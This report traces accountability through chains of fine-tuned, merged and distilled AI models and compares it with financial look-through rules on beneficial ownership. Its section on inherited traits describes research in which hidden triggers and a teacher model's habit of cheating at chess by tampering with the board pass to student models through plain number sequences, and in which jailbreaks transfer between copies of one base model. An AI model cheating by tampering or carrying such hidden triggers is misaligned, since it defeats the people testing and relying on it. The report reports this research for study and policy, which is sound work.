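# Tracing accountability through chains of fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

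## How models descend from other models

An AI model's lineage is the record of which existing models were used to make it, and how. Few developers start from nothing, because training a large language model takes an enormous amount of computing. Once one organisation has done this, others can adapt the result at a fraction of the cost, or train a new model on the text it produces. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs these relations from the records of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, as of February 2026. Its network contains 685,139 models, of which only 61,386 have no recorded parent.

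A parent is a model used to make another model, and a descendant is any model made using it, directly or through intermediate models. Someone harmed by a model usually sees only the last company in the chain. A company earlier in the chain may have caused the fault and may know more about it than anyone downstream.

### Weights

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program combines the input text with the weights, layer after layer, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the weights by comparing the model's predictions with real text, adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over a vast body of data. Because the weights contain what the model has learned, anyone who copies the file containing them has copied the model.

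Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which anyone may download and alter within the terms of the licence, while developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the answers. Outsiders cannot average or compress a closed model's weights, but they can train other models on its answers, so closed models have descendants too. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand from technical reports and found closed models among the ancestors of all but one family.

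### The operations

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new data. The parent's weights all carry over as the starting point, and the output is a file of the same size and shape in which every weight may have changed, usually only slightly. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a method for identifying what a merged model contains, reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more between fine-tunes of the same base, where 1 would mean that the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction.

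An adapter is a cheaper variant. The developer freezes the parent's weights and trains a small add-on. In the most common technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the add-on changes each weight matrix W₀ only by the product of two thin matrices. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula, which with the letters changed reads

W = W₀ + (α/r) · UV

where U has only r columns, V has only r rows, and α sets the size of the change. The number r is the adapter's rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. People often publish the adapter by itself. Such a file contains none of the parent's weights and is useless without them, which is awkward for any rule that asks only what a file contains.

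Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, so the model can run on cheaper machines. The result is a coarser copy of a single parent model, made without new training data.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape, number by number, with no further training. As *modelDNA* explains, the mainstream methods all come close to a weighted average. Each parent's weights therefore carry over in proportion to its share. One of these methods, task arithmetic, subtracts the shared base from each fine-tune, scales the differences and adds them back to the base. This is algebraically the same as a weighted sum of the base and the fine-tunes, with shares that add up to one.

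Distillation does not require the parent's weights. A student model trains to reproduce the outputs of its parent, the teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compare two forms. In the simpler form, the student trains on text written by the teacher, which anyone with access to the teacher's answers can collect. In the other, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. This gives the student much more information, but it requires access to those probabilities. The student may start from random weights or from the weights of a third model. If it starts from a third model, it has two parents, one that supplied its starting weights and one that supplied the outputs it trained on.

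Training on synthetic data works much like the simpler form of distillation. One model writes, rewrites or labels material, and another trains on it. Hong and colleagues reserve the term distillation for training that is meant to mimic the teacher. In practice, a developer using synthetic data can be more removed from the model that produced it, because the data may pass through several parties first, and developers sometimes collect it unintentionally. Hong and colleagues recount that Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4 attributes some of that model's false statements to text written by Claude 3, which the company had collected from the web without meaning to.

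Wei and colleagues count 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges in their network. Hugging Face's parentage records mostly concern weights, so they contain little about distillation or synthetic data.

### Five models

In a hypothetical example, Company 1 trains model A from random weights, using 6×10²⁴ operations (individual arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training compute). Company 2 fine-tunes A into B with 20% of that amount, and Company 3 fine-tunes B into C with another 20%. A hobbyist then merges C in equal parts with S, a separate fine-tune of A, and publishes the result as D. Company 4 trains model E from new random weights on text that D generated.

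| Model | Publisher | New compute | Inherits weights from | Learns from the outputs of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Company 1 | 6×10²⁴ | none | none |
| B | Company 2 | 1.2×10²⁴ | A | none |
| C | Company 3 | 1.2×10²⁴ | B, and through it A | none |
| D | a hobbyist | almost none | C and S, and through them A and B | none |
| E | Company 4 | a full training run | none | D |

A little algebra shows what the merge does. Write b, c and s for the changes that Company 2, Company 3 and the maker of S made to the weights. Then C = A + b + c and S = A + s, and half of each gives

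D = A + ½b + ½c + ½s

D contains Company 1's weights in full and everyone else's contribution at half strength. Its behaviour need not follow the same proportions, because halving a change in weights can leave a learned behaviour nearly intact or remove it entirely. Only testing D would show which has happened.

### Several parents per model

D has two parents and descends from A by two routes. A record with one box for "base model" cannot show this, so researchers draw lineage as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows in which any number of arrows can lead to the same point.

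The shape of the graph depends on which relationships count as links. If only inherited weights count, it resembles a collection of family trees, because merges, which combine several parent models, make up about 2% of the models that Wei and colleagues counted. Few downloads go to models with long lineages. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, models with two or more rounds of derivation receive 7% of downloads.

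The family trees of models become interconnected when they include the use of one model's outputs in building another. Hong and colleagues recorded 13 kinds of dependency, including models that filter another model's training data or grade its answers, and datasets made from other datasets. Across the 15 model families they studied, they found 2,778 distinct links, some of them nine steps back from the finished model. The map of OLMo 3, a model family whose makers publish an unusual amount about its training, has 681 points and 1,357 links by itself. Most of the links in the larger maps lie in the preparation of training data. Closed developers seldom describe that process, which is the main reason the maps of their models are small.

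Some of the maps contain loops. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in rounds on its own earlier output. Counting each saved version of the weights as a separate model removes such loops but makes the record much longer.

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the firm VAIL, lists NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B as a further-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The parent's name records two ancestors of its own. DeepSeek made it by training weights from Alibaba's Qwen on text generated by DeepSeek's R1. The American company's release therefore derives from one Chinese company's weights and, indirectly, from the output of another's model.

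### Four questions about origin

"Where does this model come from?" can mean several things. Chang and colleagues separate six kinds of information about a model's supply chain, and four of them cover most of what an authority would ask about other parties. Who published the model? Whose weights does it contain? Whose outputs did it learn from? Who runs it now? (The remaining two kinds concern the sources of the training data and the model's observed behaviour.)

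A model's publisher, the source of its weights and its host can be three different companies, as they were for Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor released in March 2026. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) notes that Cursor did not disclose the underlying model. After users spotted traces of it, Cursor confirmed to them that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks AI's training and hosting platform, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. These disclosures do not establish whose outputs Composer 2 learned from.

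Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base, which means Cursor used roughly three times as much as Moonshot. In the imaginary chain, Company 2 used a fifth as much as Company 1. Both cases are fine-tuning, and a rule that treats them alike will look odd in one of them.

### Why descent matters for accountability

The most obvious use of lineage is to warn people. Suppose researchers find that A has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. Company 1 can tell its own customers, but the users of B, C and D may never have heard of Company 1. Cisco points out that a company's inventory of models, if sorted by publisher, can miss relationships between models from different companies, so after an incident nobody knows which models to check.

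Licences raise a similar problem across several steps of descent. The makers of OLMo 3 avoided using Llama models directly because they considered Meta's licence too restrictive. Hong and colleagues nevertheless found that OLMo 3 uses some prompts that had been rewritten with Llama 3.1. The prompts came from a dataset that had taken them from another dataset, whose makers did the rewriting. Hong and colleagues call this only a potential violation, and whether it breaches the licence is a legal question. Licence terms also change when one model is built from another's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, reports that licences drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft terms require that derived works stay equally open). Some of those changes may be lawful, but a buyer cannot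 tell whether a change was lawful by reading only the last licence.

When a law bases safety duties on the amount of computation used to make a model, those duties depend on the model's descent. Company 3 used 1.2×10²⁴ operations to make C, while the whole chain ending in C used 8.4×10²⁴. An authority must decide which figure counts, and only someone who knows about A and B can calculate the larger one. Which links in the chain should carry responsibility is a separate question.

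Restrictions by country of origin are the most obvious case in which a model's lineage must be known. In April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives opened an inquiry into American companies that build on Chinese models, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). By July, the committees were looking at open-weight models in consumer platforms and business software generally (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). Anysphere, which SpaceX had since bought, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models (Faisal, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

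A ban of this kind has to specify the risk it is meant to address. If the concern is that a foreign company could read users' data or switch off a service, it matters who runs the model. Chang and colleagues observe that the publisher of a downloaded model may have no continuing access to it. If the concern is a planted behaviour, the weights matter wherever the server is.

### What passes from parent to descendant

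A model's descent matters more because traits don't always disappear quickly. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case of this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers. They then train a student, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining answers without giving it the instruction. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal to test whether it has picked up the teacher's preference.

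In Feng and colleagues' version of the experiment, students were trained on number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. With about 25,800 sequences, a student trained through a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student trained by updating all its weights did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the student trained on all its weights also picked up the preference strongly. Nief and colleagues had concluded from a similar contrast that the effect was specific to adapters, which now looks wrong.

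Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues tested this on small models of 160 million weights, varying the random starting point and the order of the training data. They measured how much more likely a student was to name the target animal than a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students beat every control, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among those that did. When both the starting point and the data order differed, 19% beat every control, and their median rise was 0.8 points. A shared base therefore helps greatly but is not strictly required. But when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

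*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason for the usual pattern. The teacher's bias leaves traces in the numbers, and these traces depend partly on the teacher's internal make-up, so they mainly affect students with the same make-up. This suggests that hidden traits would pass weakly from D to model E, which Company 4 trained from fresh weights on D's text. E could still learn traits that D's text openly displays, as any student can.

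In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits less innocent than a favourite animal also pass from teacher to student when both share a base model. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, using the teacher's probabilities. The student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. In a second experiment they steered a teacher to cheat at a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the board or the software. Students trained on that teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the untouched model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers. In both experiments the students' training data contained only numbers, so reading it would not have revealed the trait. The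 traits were weaker in the students than in the teachers, and whether they transferred depended on the training set-up.

A model built directly from another model's weights also inherits weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave copies of many base models the same safety training, then attacked them with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Two copies of the same base model failed on nearly the same prompts, while two models trained separately on the same data differed noticeably more. If that holds for larger models and for safety training as varied as real companies use, a jailbreak that works on B is a good first guess for an attack on S, even though B and S come from different makers who may not know of each other.

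## How financial supervisors look through chains of ownership

A company can own shares in another company, which can own a third, and the law treats each as a separate person with its own property and debts. Honest businesses use such chains to limit their losses or to operate abroad, but people can also use them to hide money they own. *The Puppet Masters* (2011), a World Bank and United Nations study of grand corruption, examined 213 cases and found that 150 involved at least one company, trust or similar vehicle that hid who owned the money.

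Financial supervisors look through a chain of ownership by applying a rule to the ultimate owner instead of to the company named in the contract.

### The standard method

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, defines a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf a transaction takes place. A natural person is a human being, so the search for a beneficial owner cannot stop at another company.

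Legislators then set a threshold, usually 25% of the shares or votes, which is the highest the FATF standard allows. A lower threshold catches more owners but makes more people file, and with any threshold, evaders know how much they can safely hold. If five partners each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches 25%.

When a company holds 40% of the shares, the investigator next has to trace who owns that company, who owns its owners, and so on, often through the company records of several countries. One person may hold shares by several routes, and the investigator has to add those holdings together.

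People can control a company without owning many of its shares, so the standard also includes a test for control by other means. For example, someone with 5% of the shares may have a contractual right to appoint most of the directors, and someone with none may control the company through a nominee, who holds shares in their own name on another's behalf. If neither test identifies an owner, the FATF standard requires banks to identify the company's senior manager. Banks therefore always have a name to record, but it may be that of an employee who owns none of the company.

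Governments leave much of the work of identifying companies' owners to banks, lawyers, accountants and the firms that set up companies. These gatekeepers must identify a company's owner before they accept it as a customer, and must take reasonable steps to verify what the customer tells them. Banks have the most leverage because a company is of little use without a bank account. Many countries also require companies to declare their owners in a central register.

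The last element is a penalty for lying. Under the US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, a person who wilfully gives false ownership information can face two years in prison. Such penalties work only if someone checks the information. In 2018 the UK won its first conviction for filing false information with the company register, against the businessman Kevin Brewer. He had set up a company in the name of a serving minister to show that nobody checked, and had then told the minister about it.

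### One chain under two rules

Suppose that a person, X, owns 50% of company P, and P owns 50% of company Q. How much of Q does X own?

One way to calculate indirect ownership is to multiply the stakes. If X owns half of a company that owns half of Q, X's indirect stake in Q is 25%, which is roughly X's share of Q's profits if both companies pay out all their profits. The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation uses this method and adds up the results when ownership runs through several chains. Its threshold is "25% or more", so X just qualifies as a beneficial owner of Q.

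US sanctions law leads to a different result. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps lists of blocked persons, with whom Americans may not deal. Under its 50 percent rule, a company is also blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, even if the company is not on a list. OFAC applies this test again at each step in the chain. If X is blocked, so is P, and because P owns half of Q, Q is blocked too. OFAC also adds together the stakes of different blocked persons. In an example from its guidance, reproduced in Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*, a company is blocked because two blocked persons each own 25% of it.

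The two methods can disagree in either direction. In the table, X is the only blocked person.

| Chain | X's share of the last company, by multiplication | Blocked under the US sanctions rule? |
|---|---|---|
| X holds 50% of P, and P holds 50% of Q | 25% | yes |
| The same, and Q holds 50% of R | 12.5% | yes |
| X holds 49% of P, and P holds 100% of Q | 49% | no |
| X holds 25% of P1 and 25% of P2, each of which holds 50% of Q | 25% | no |

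X has a 25% interest in Q in both the top and bottom rows, but the sanctions rule blocks Q only in the top row. In the bottom row, X does not hold half of either P1 or P2, so OFAC attributes none of Q to X. Multiplying the stakes measures X's financial interest in Q. The step-by-step rule is closer to a measure of control, since someone who controls P can use all of P's votes in Q. Under that rule, every company in a chain of 50% stakes is blocked, however long the chain, even though X's financial interest halves with each link.

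The UK uses another method. A person who has a majority of P, or some equivalent power over it, counts as holding all of P's shares in Q, and anyone else counts as holding none. If P owns 50% of Q, then owning 50% of P alone gives X no reportable stake in Q, while owning 51% gives X a 50% stake.

OFAC's rule counts only ownership, which makes it simple to apply but also lets people avoid it. A blocked person who cuts their stake in a company to 49% and continues to run it does not trigger the rule, although OFAC advises caution about dealing with such companies and can still add them to its lists by name.

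### Export controls and the cost of not knowing

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports to the foreign companies on its Entity List. For years the restrictions did not cover a listed company's subsidiaries unless BIS had listed them too, so the company could keep buying through a new subsidiary until BIS listed that one as well. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties.

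The rule also dealt with customers whose ownership is unclear. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner must find out how large the stake is. If it cannot, it needs a licence or an applicable exception before it ships. BIS does not have to prove that the stake reaches 50% for this requirement to apply.

There is almost no experience of applying this rule, because BIS suspended it in November 2025, about six weeks after publishing it, as part of a trade truce between the United States and China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the same truce. As of December 2026, the rule has no effect,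 but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. A rule that covers every subsidiary of a foreign group affects far more trade than a list of names does, which also makes it valuable in trade negotiations.

### When a bank cannot see inside a fund

Bank regulation has more developed rules for handling missing information. Banks must finance part of their business with their shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses do not fall on depositors. Regulators give riskier assets higher risk weights, and the basic minimum capital requirement is 8% of the weighted total. A $100 loan with a risk weight of 100% requires $8 of capital.

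An investment fund is hard to risk-weight because its risk depends on what it holds. The Basel Committee's *Equity investments in funds*, part of the international standard for bank capital, requires a bank to look through the fund and weight each asset as if the bank owned it directly. This requirement applies if the fund reports its holdings in enough detail and at least as often as the bank itself reports, and an independent party verifies them. A bank that lacks the data to calculate the weights may use someone else's calculation, but it must then multiply the resulting weights by 1.2.

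A bank that cannot meet these conditions may work from the fund's mandate, which states what the fund is allowed to buy. The bank must assume that the fund has put as much as the mandate permits into the assets with the highest capital requirements, then as much as possible into the next highest, and so on. If it cannot do this either, it must apply a risk weight of 1,250%. Since 8% of 1,250% is 100%, the bank has to finance the whole investment with its own capital.

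For example, a bank might have $10 million in a fund with no debts. The fund owns ordinary corporate bonds with a risk weight of 100%, and its mandate lets it buy corporate bonds of any quality.

| What the bank has to go on | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Verified holdings and its own calculation | 100% | $0.8 million |
| Verified holdings and another party's calculation | 120% | $0.96 million |
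| The mandate only | 150% | $1.2 million |
| Neither | 1,250% | $10 million |

The rows differ only in how much the bank knows about the fund. The Basel Committee's *Capital requirements for banks' equity investments in funds* says the hierarchy is meant to promote due diligence by banks and transparent reporting by funds. A fund that wants banks as investors therefore has a reason to show them its accounts.

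Funds often hold other funds, and the standard covers that too. Suppose a bank invests in fund A, which invests in fund B, which invests in fund C. For A's stake in B, the bank may use any of the methods it has the information for. For B's stake in C, it may look through only if it also looked through B. Otherwise it must apply the 1,250% weight to that stake. The same condition applies to every layer further down, so one gap in the chain puts the 1,250% weight on everything beyond it, however well the funds at the far end report.

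The verification is weaker than it sounds, because the standard does not require an external audit and in some cases allows the fund's own management company to do the verifying. The rule is still strong because the supervisor does not have to prove that anybody hid anything. The bank chose to buy the fund, and it can avoid the charge by obtaining the information or investing elsewhere.

### Hidden shareholders in China

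In May 2019 the Chinese authorities took over Baoshang Bank in Inner Mongolia. Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who led the takeover, later published an account of his team's findings, translated in Pekingnology's *How Tomorrow Group's Baoshang Bank Failed*. On paper the bank had 79 institutional shareholders, which together held 97.05% of its shares. In fact 35 of them, with stakes averaging about 2.6% each, belonged to a single conglomerate, Tomorrow Group, and together held 89.27%.

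Tomorrow also hid its borrowing behind shell companies. Between 2005 and 2019 it took 156 billion yuan out of Baoshang through 347 loans to 209 such companies, and every loan went bad. Banks normally face limits on lending to their own shareholders, but these limits don't work if nobody knows that the same owner controls both lender and borrower. In a December 2015 disclosure, Baoshang put its bad loans at 1.60% of the total. Regulators later inspected its assets and found a capital shortfall of 220 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *How China Kept Baoshang From Setting Off Domino Effect* (2020).

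*Corporate Governance Is No Substitute for Effective Supervision Over Banks* (Ling, 2020) argues that regulators contributed to the problem by accepting investments from industrial groups in the belief that nobody could control a bank with a small stake. Shareholders, it says, got round this by hiding behind shell companies. Besides its stake in Baoshang, Tomorrow held about 25.75% of Harbin Bank through five related companies, according to Caixin's *Conglomerate Holds Hidden Stake in Bank That Abandoned Listing* (2018).

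China's banking regulator tightened its rules on bank shareholders in January 2018. According to the law firm Han Kun, the new measures strengthened the "look-through examination" of shareholders in response to investors who had used borrowed money or nominees to buy into banks. *China tightens scrutiny on commercial lender shareholders* (Metro US) reports that anyone buying more than 5% of a bank needed the regulator's approval, and that major shareholders had to disclose their ownership up to the ultimate holder. An investor could hold a major stake in at most two banks, or control one. Conventus Law (2018) adds that investors had to use their own funds and could not act as nominees, and that one institution could not use financial products such as trust plans to control more than 5% of a bank.

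The Baoshang case explains why China adopted these rules, but it is a poor test of them. Tomorrow had already taken about 150 billion yuan when a task force began looking into it in May 2017.

Better ownership rules might not have been enough. Zhou describes local regulators who took bribes, meddled in Baoshang's appointments and borrowed from the bank through their own companies. Caixin's *China’s Graft Busters Reveal ‘Shocking’ Corruption Among Local Regulators* (2021) reports that five former regulators in Inner Mongolia took more than 700 million yuan in bribes, mostly connected with Baoshang. Zhou wants supervisors to look behind nominee shareholdings. He also suggests that they hire and pay the auditors themselves, since a bank that pays its own auditor can buy a favourable report.

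A draft revision of China's banking supervision law would strengthen the legal basis for look-through supervision. It extends regulation from banks to their major shareholders and actual controllers, according to Xinhua's *Lawmakers review draft revision to banking supervision and regulation law* (2025). Han Kun (2026) defines a major shareholder as one with a 5% stake or significant influence. Lawmakers began a second reading in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China seeks to revise banking regulation law to strengthen consumer protection* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not list the revision among the laws adopted at the legislature's session in early November.

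### Do gatekeepers check?

The best evidence on gatekeepers comes from a field experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reported in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up a company. International standards require such firms to obtain proof of identity. Some emails came from a customer in a low-risk country such as Norway. Others came from a customer whose profile suggested corruption (a government procurement consultant from a country with a poor record) or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers assigned these versions at random, so systematic differences in the replies must come from differences in the emails.

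Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.

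The email exchanges stopped short of a sale, so some of these firms might have demanded documents later. Many firms never answered, which could mean that they were cautious or that they had too much email. The emails are also well over a decade old. Still, the experiment measured what firms did when they did not know that anyone was watching, which few studies of financial regulation have done. It also shows what happens when firms are paid by the customers they are supposed to check and nobody penalises them for careless answers.

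FATF's assessments, which cover whole countries, are nearly as discouraging. Its assessors give one rating for whether a country has the required laws and another for whether those laws produce results. In a 2022 report on 120 jurisdictions, FATF found that 52% had the necessary laws and regulations on company ownership, but only 9% met its requirements for effectiveness. These ratings are the judgments of visiting experts and do not measure how often a recorded owner is the real one, but the gap between the two figures is too wide for harsh grading to explain.

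### What registers contain

The UK opened a public register of "people with significant control" in 2016, which let outsiders check the entries. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness found more than 10,000 companies that had declared a foreign company as their owner, although the law generally requires a person. It also found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old, and five people listed as the owners of more than 6,000 companies between them.

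Counts made by a program include careless errors, such as an owner aged one, but miss skilful lies, such as naming a plausible adult who has lent their name to somebody else. At the time, Companies House, which runs the register, had little power to question what companies filed.

The UK later created a separate register for foreign companies that own British property. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) found no public information on the beneficial owners of about 70% of these properties. Much of the gap came from trusts. The government withheld their details from the public, so even accurate entries about trustees could leave outsiders unable to tell who benefits.

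Requiring owners to be registered seems to have changed some people's behaviour. Scottish limited partnerships, a legal form that had become popular with money launderers, had to declare their owners from 2017. Global Witness reported that new registrations of these partnerships fell by about 80% from their peak in late 2015. Some users may have moved to another legal form or country, which the registration figures don't measure.

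Studies of a US disclosure rule for property buyers have reached conflicting results. In 2016 the US Treasury ordered title insurers, the companies that insure a buyer's claim to a property, to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes for cash in Manhattan and Miami. Hundtofte and Rantala (2018), in *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets*, found that all-cash purchases by companies fell by about 70%. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The Impact of Beneficial Ownership Transparency on Illicit Purchases of U.S. Property*, studied the policy as the Treasury extended it to more places and found no clear effect. They suggest that buyers may not have expected anyone to check or act on the information. Neither result alone is enough to show whether disclosure works.

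### Long chains

Long chains of companies are common and not suspicious in themselves. The *World Investment Report 2016*, from the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, found that more than 40% of foreign subsidiaries were connected to their owners through several cross-border links, involving three countries on average. The 100 largest multinationals each had more than 500 subsidiaries, arranged in an average of seven layers.

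*Uncovering Offshore Financial Centers* (Garcia-Bernardo, Fichtner and colleagues, 2017) maps 71 million ownership links between companies worldwide. It distinguishes places where chains tend to end from places they pass through. Five countries, including the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, handled most of the traffic passing through. A supervisor following a chain may therefore depend as much on the records of a respectable country in the middle as on those of a tax haven at the end.

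A register that is adequate for looking up one company may be a poor tool for tracing a long chain of ownership, because errors build up along the chain. If the owner recorded at each link is right 90% of the time and errors at different links are unrelated, the probability that a chain of seven links is right throughout is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The real error rates are unknown, however, and mistakes tend to cluster where somebody is hiding something.

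### The law since 2022

In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a rule that gave any member of the public access to ownership registers. A company and a company owner in Luxembourg had objected to the publication of ownership data. The court held that open access seriously interfered with privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries soon closed their registers to the public.

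The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering can have a legitimate interest in the data, and EU laws adopted in 2024 give them access on that basis. The laws also require banks to report discrepancies between the register and what they know about a customer, and let registrars inspect a company's premises. The regulation with the 25% threshold applies from July 2027 and allows the European Commission to lower the threshold to 15% for riskier kinds of company. In principle, these changes should make the registers more accurate than before, but fewer people will be able to look at them. The British errors came to light because anybody could download the data, and the EU will lose some of that free checking.

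In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act required millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. In March 2025, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted American companies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already supplied. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners. Randall (2026) reports in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* that 99.9% of companies are now exempt, which leaves financial advisers with less information for checking their clients.

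The Act remains law. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*). Later that month Oregon's attorney general led a coalition of 21 attorneys general in suing over the exemption (Nguyen 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*). They argue that FinCEN has exempted nearly every company that Congress meant to cover (Sidley, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*). They have also asked the court to halt the deletion, though it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun it. The exemption stands for now. A future government could restore the reporting duty fairly quickly but would have to collect any deleted data again.

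Britain has kept its register public and is trying to make it more reliable. Since March 2024 Companies House has had the power to query and reject filings. Since 18 November 2025 new directors and new people with significant control have had to prove their identity, while existing ones had a 12-month transition period. This should stop people from registering infants as owners or using ministers' names without their consent. It does less about nominees, because the check verifies only identity, and a nominee with a genuine passport can pass it without owning anything.

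### When look-through works

Look-through works best when a party is penalised for not knowing something it could find out. The Basel standard requires a bank to hold more capital against a fund if it cannot see what the fund holds. Sanctions create a similar incentive. OFAC can penalise a bank for dealing with a blocked company even if the bank did not know who owned it, so banks pay for ownership research. The firms in *Global Shell Games* had the opposite incentive, since the customer was offering them money and they had little reason to expect punishment. The case for the Basel rule rests on its incentives, not on measured results. The rule is also much easier to enforce than a duty on every small company, because it applies to institutions that a supervisor already inspects.

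The information also has to come from somebody other than the person it concerns. Britain collected declarations for years before it checked them. A custodian that holds a fund's assets, or a bank that sees a company's payments, has its own evidence, and comparing that evidence with what the person declared can expose a lie. Baoshang had shareholders' meetings, a supervisory board and internal auditors, but Tomorrow or the bank's chairman had influence over all of them. The supervisor also has to be independent, which the one in Inner Mongolia was not.

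Two features of company ownership make it easier to trace. A company's shares add up to 100%, so an investigator who has accounted for 70% knows that 30% is missing. Ownership is also largely a matter of record, because a person holds a share by being entered in a register, and an authority with power over whoever keeps the register can demand to see it. Supervisors have had the most trouble with nominee arrangements and informal control, which have no such register. Chains that cross borders are hard to trace for a related reason, since the next register may be in a country that refuses access to it.

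An AI model has no shares that must add up to 100%, so a list of its parents can be incomplete without any visible gap. But inherited weights can leave measurable traces in a descendant, whereas a company's shares look the same whoever ultimately owns them. AI policy has begun to borrow from finance. A US bill on distillation, for instance, uses a 50% test for affiliates, but that test follows the ownership of companies, not the descent of models. The Basel fall-back may be easier to adapt, because a regulator could attach stricter duties to models of unknown ancestry without first proving what that ancestry was.

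## Which link between two models should carry responsibility

Several laws and standards already connect a model to the parties behind it, but they use different links and lead to different companies for the same chain of models.

### Where the ownership analogy holds and where it fails

In a chain of models, as in a chain of companies, the last name may reveal little about the rest, and one gap in the records hides everything beyond it. In both fields, people can also avoid a legal threshold by dividing a stake, or a piece of work, into parts that each fall below it.

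The analogy first fails because copying a model does not divide it the way shares divide a company. After Company 2 downloads A, both companies have all of A, and so does anyone else who downloads it. Merges do have proportions, but D, which is half C and half S, still contains all of A.

Control is different too. A majority shareholder can replace a company's directors repeatedly, but once a copy of A is on somebody else's computer, Company 1 can't repair it, switch it off or find out who is using it. At most, it can sue over a breach of the licence. Developers keep much more control when customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. The analogy with corporate control therefore fits closed models better than open ones.

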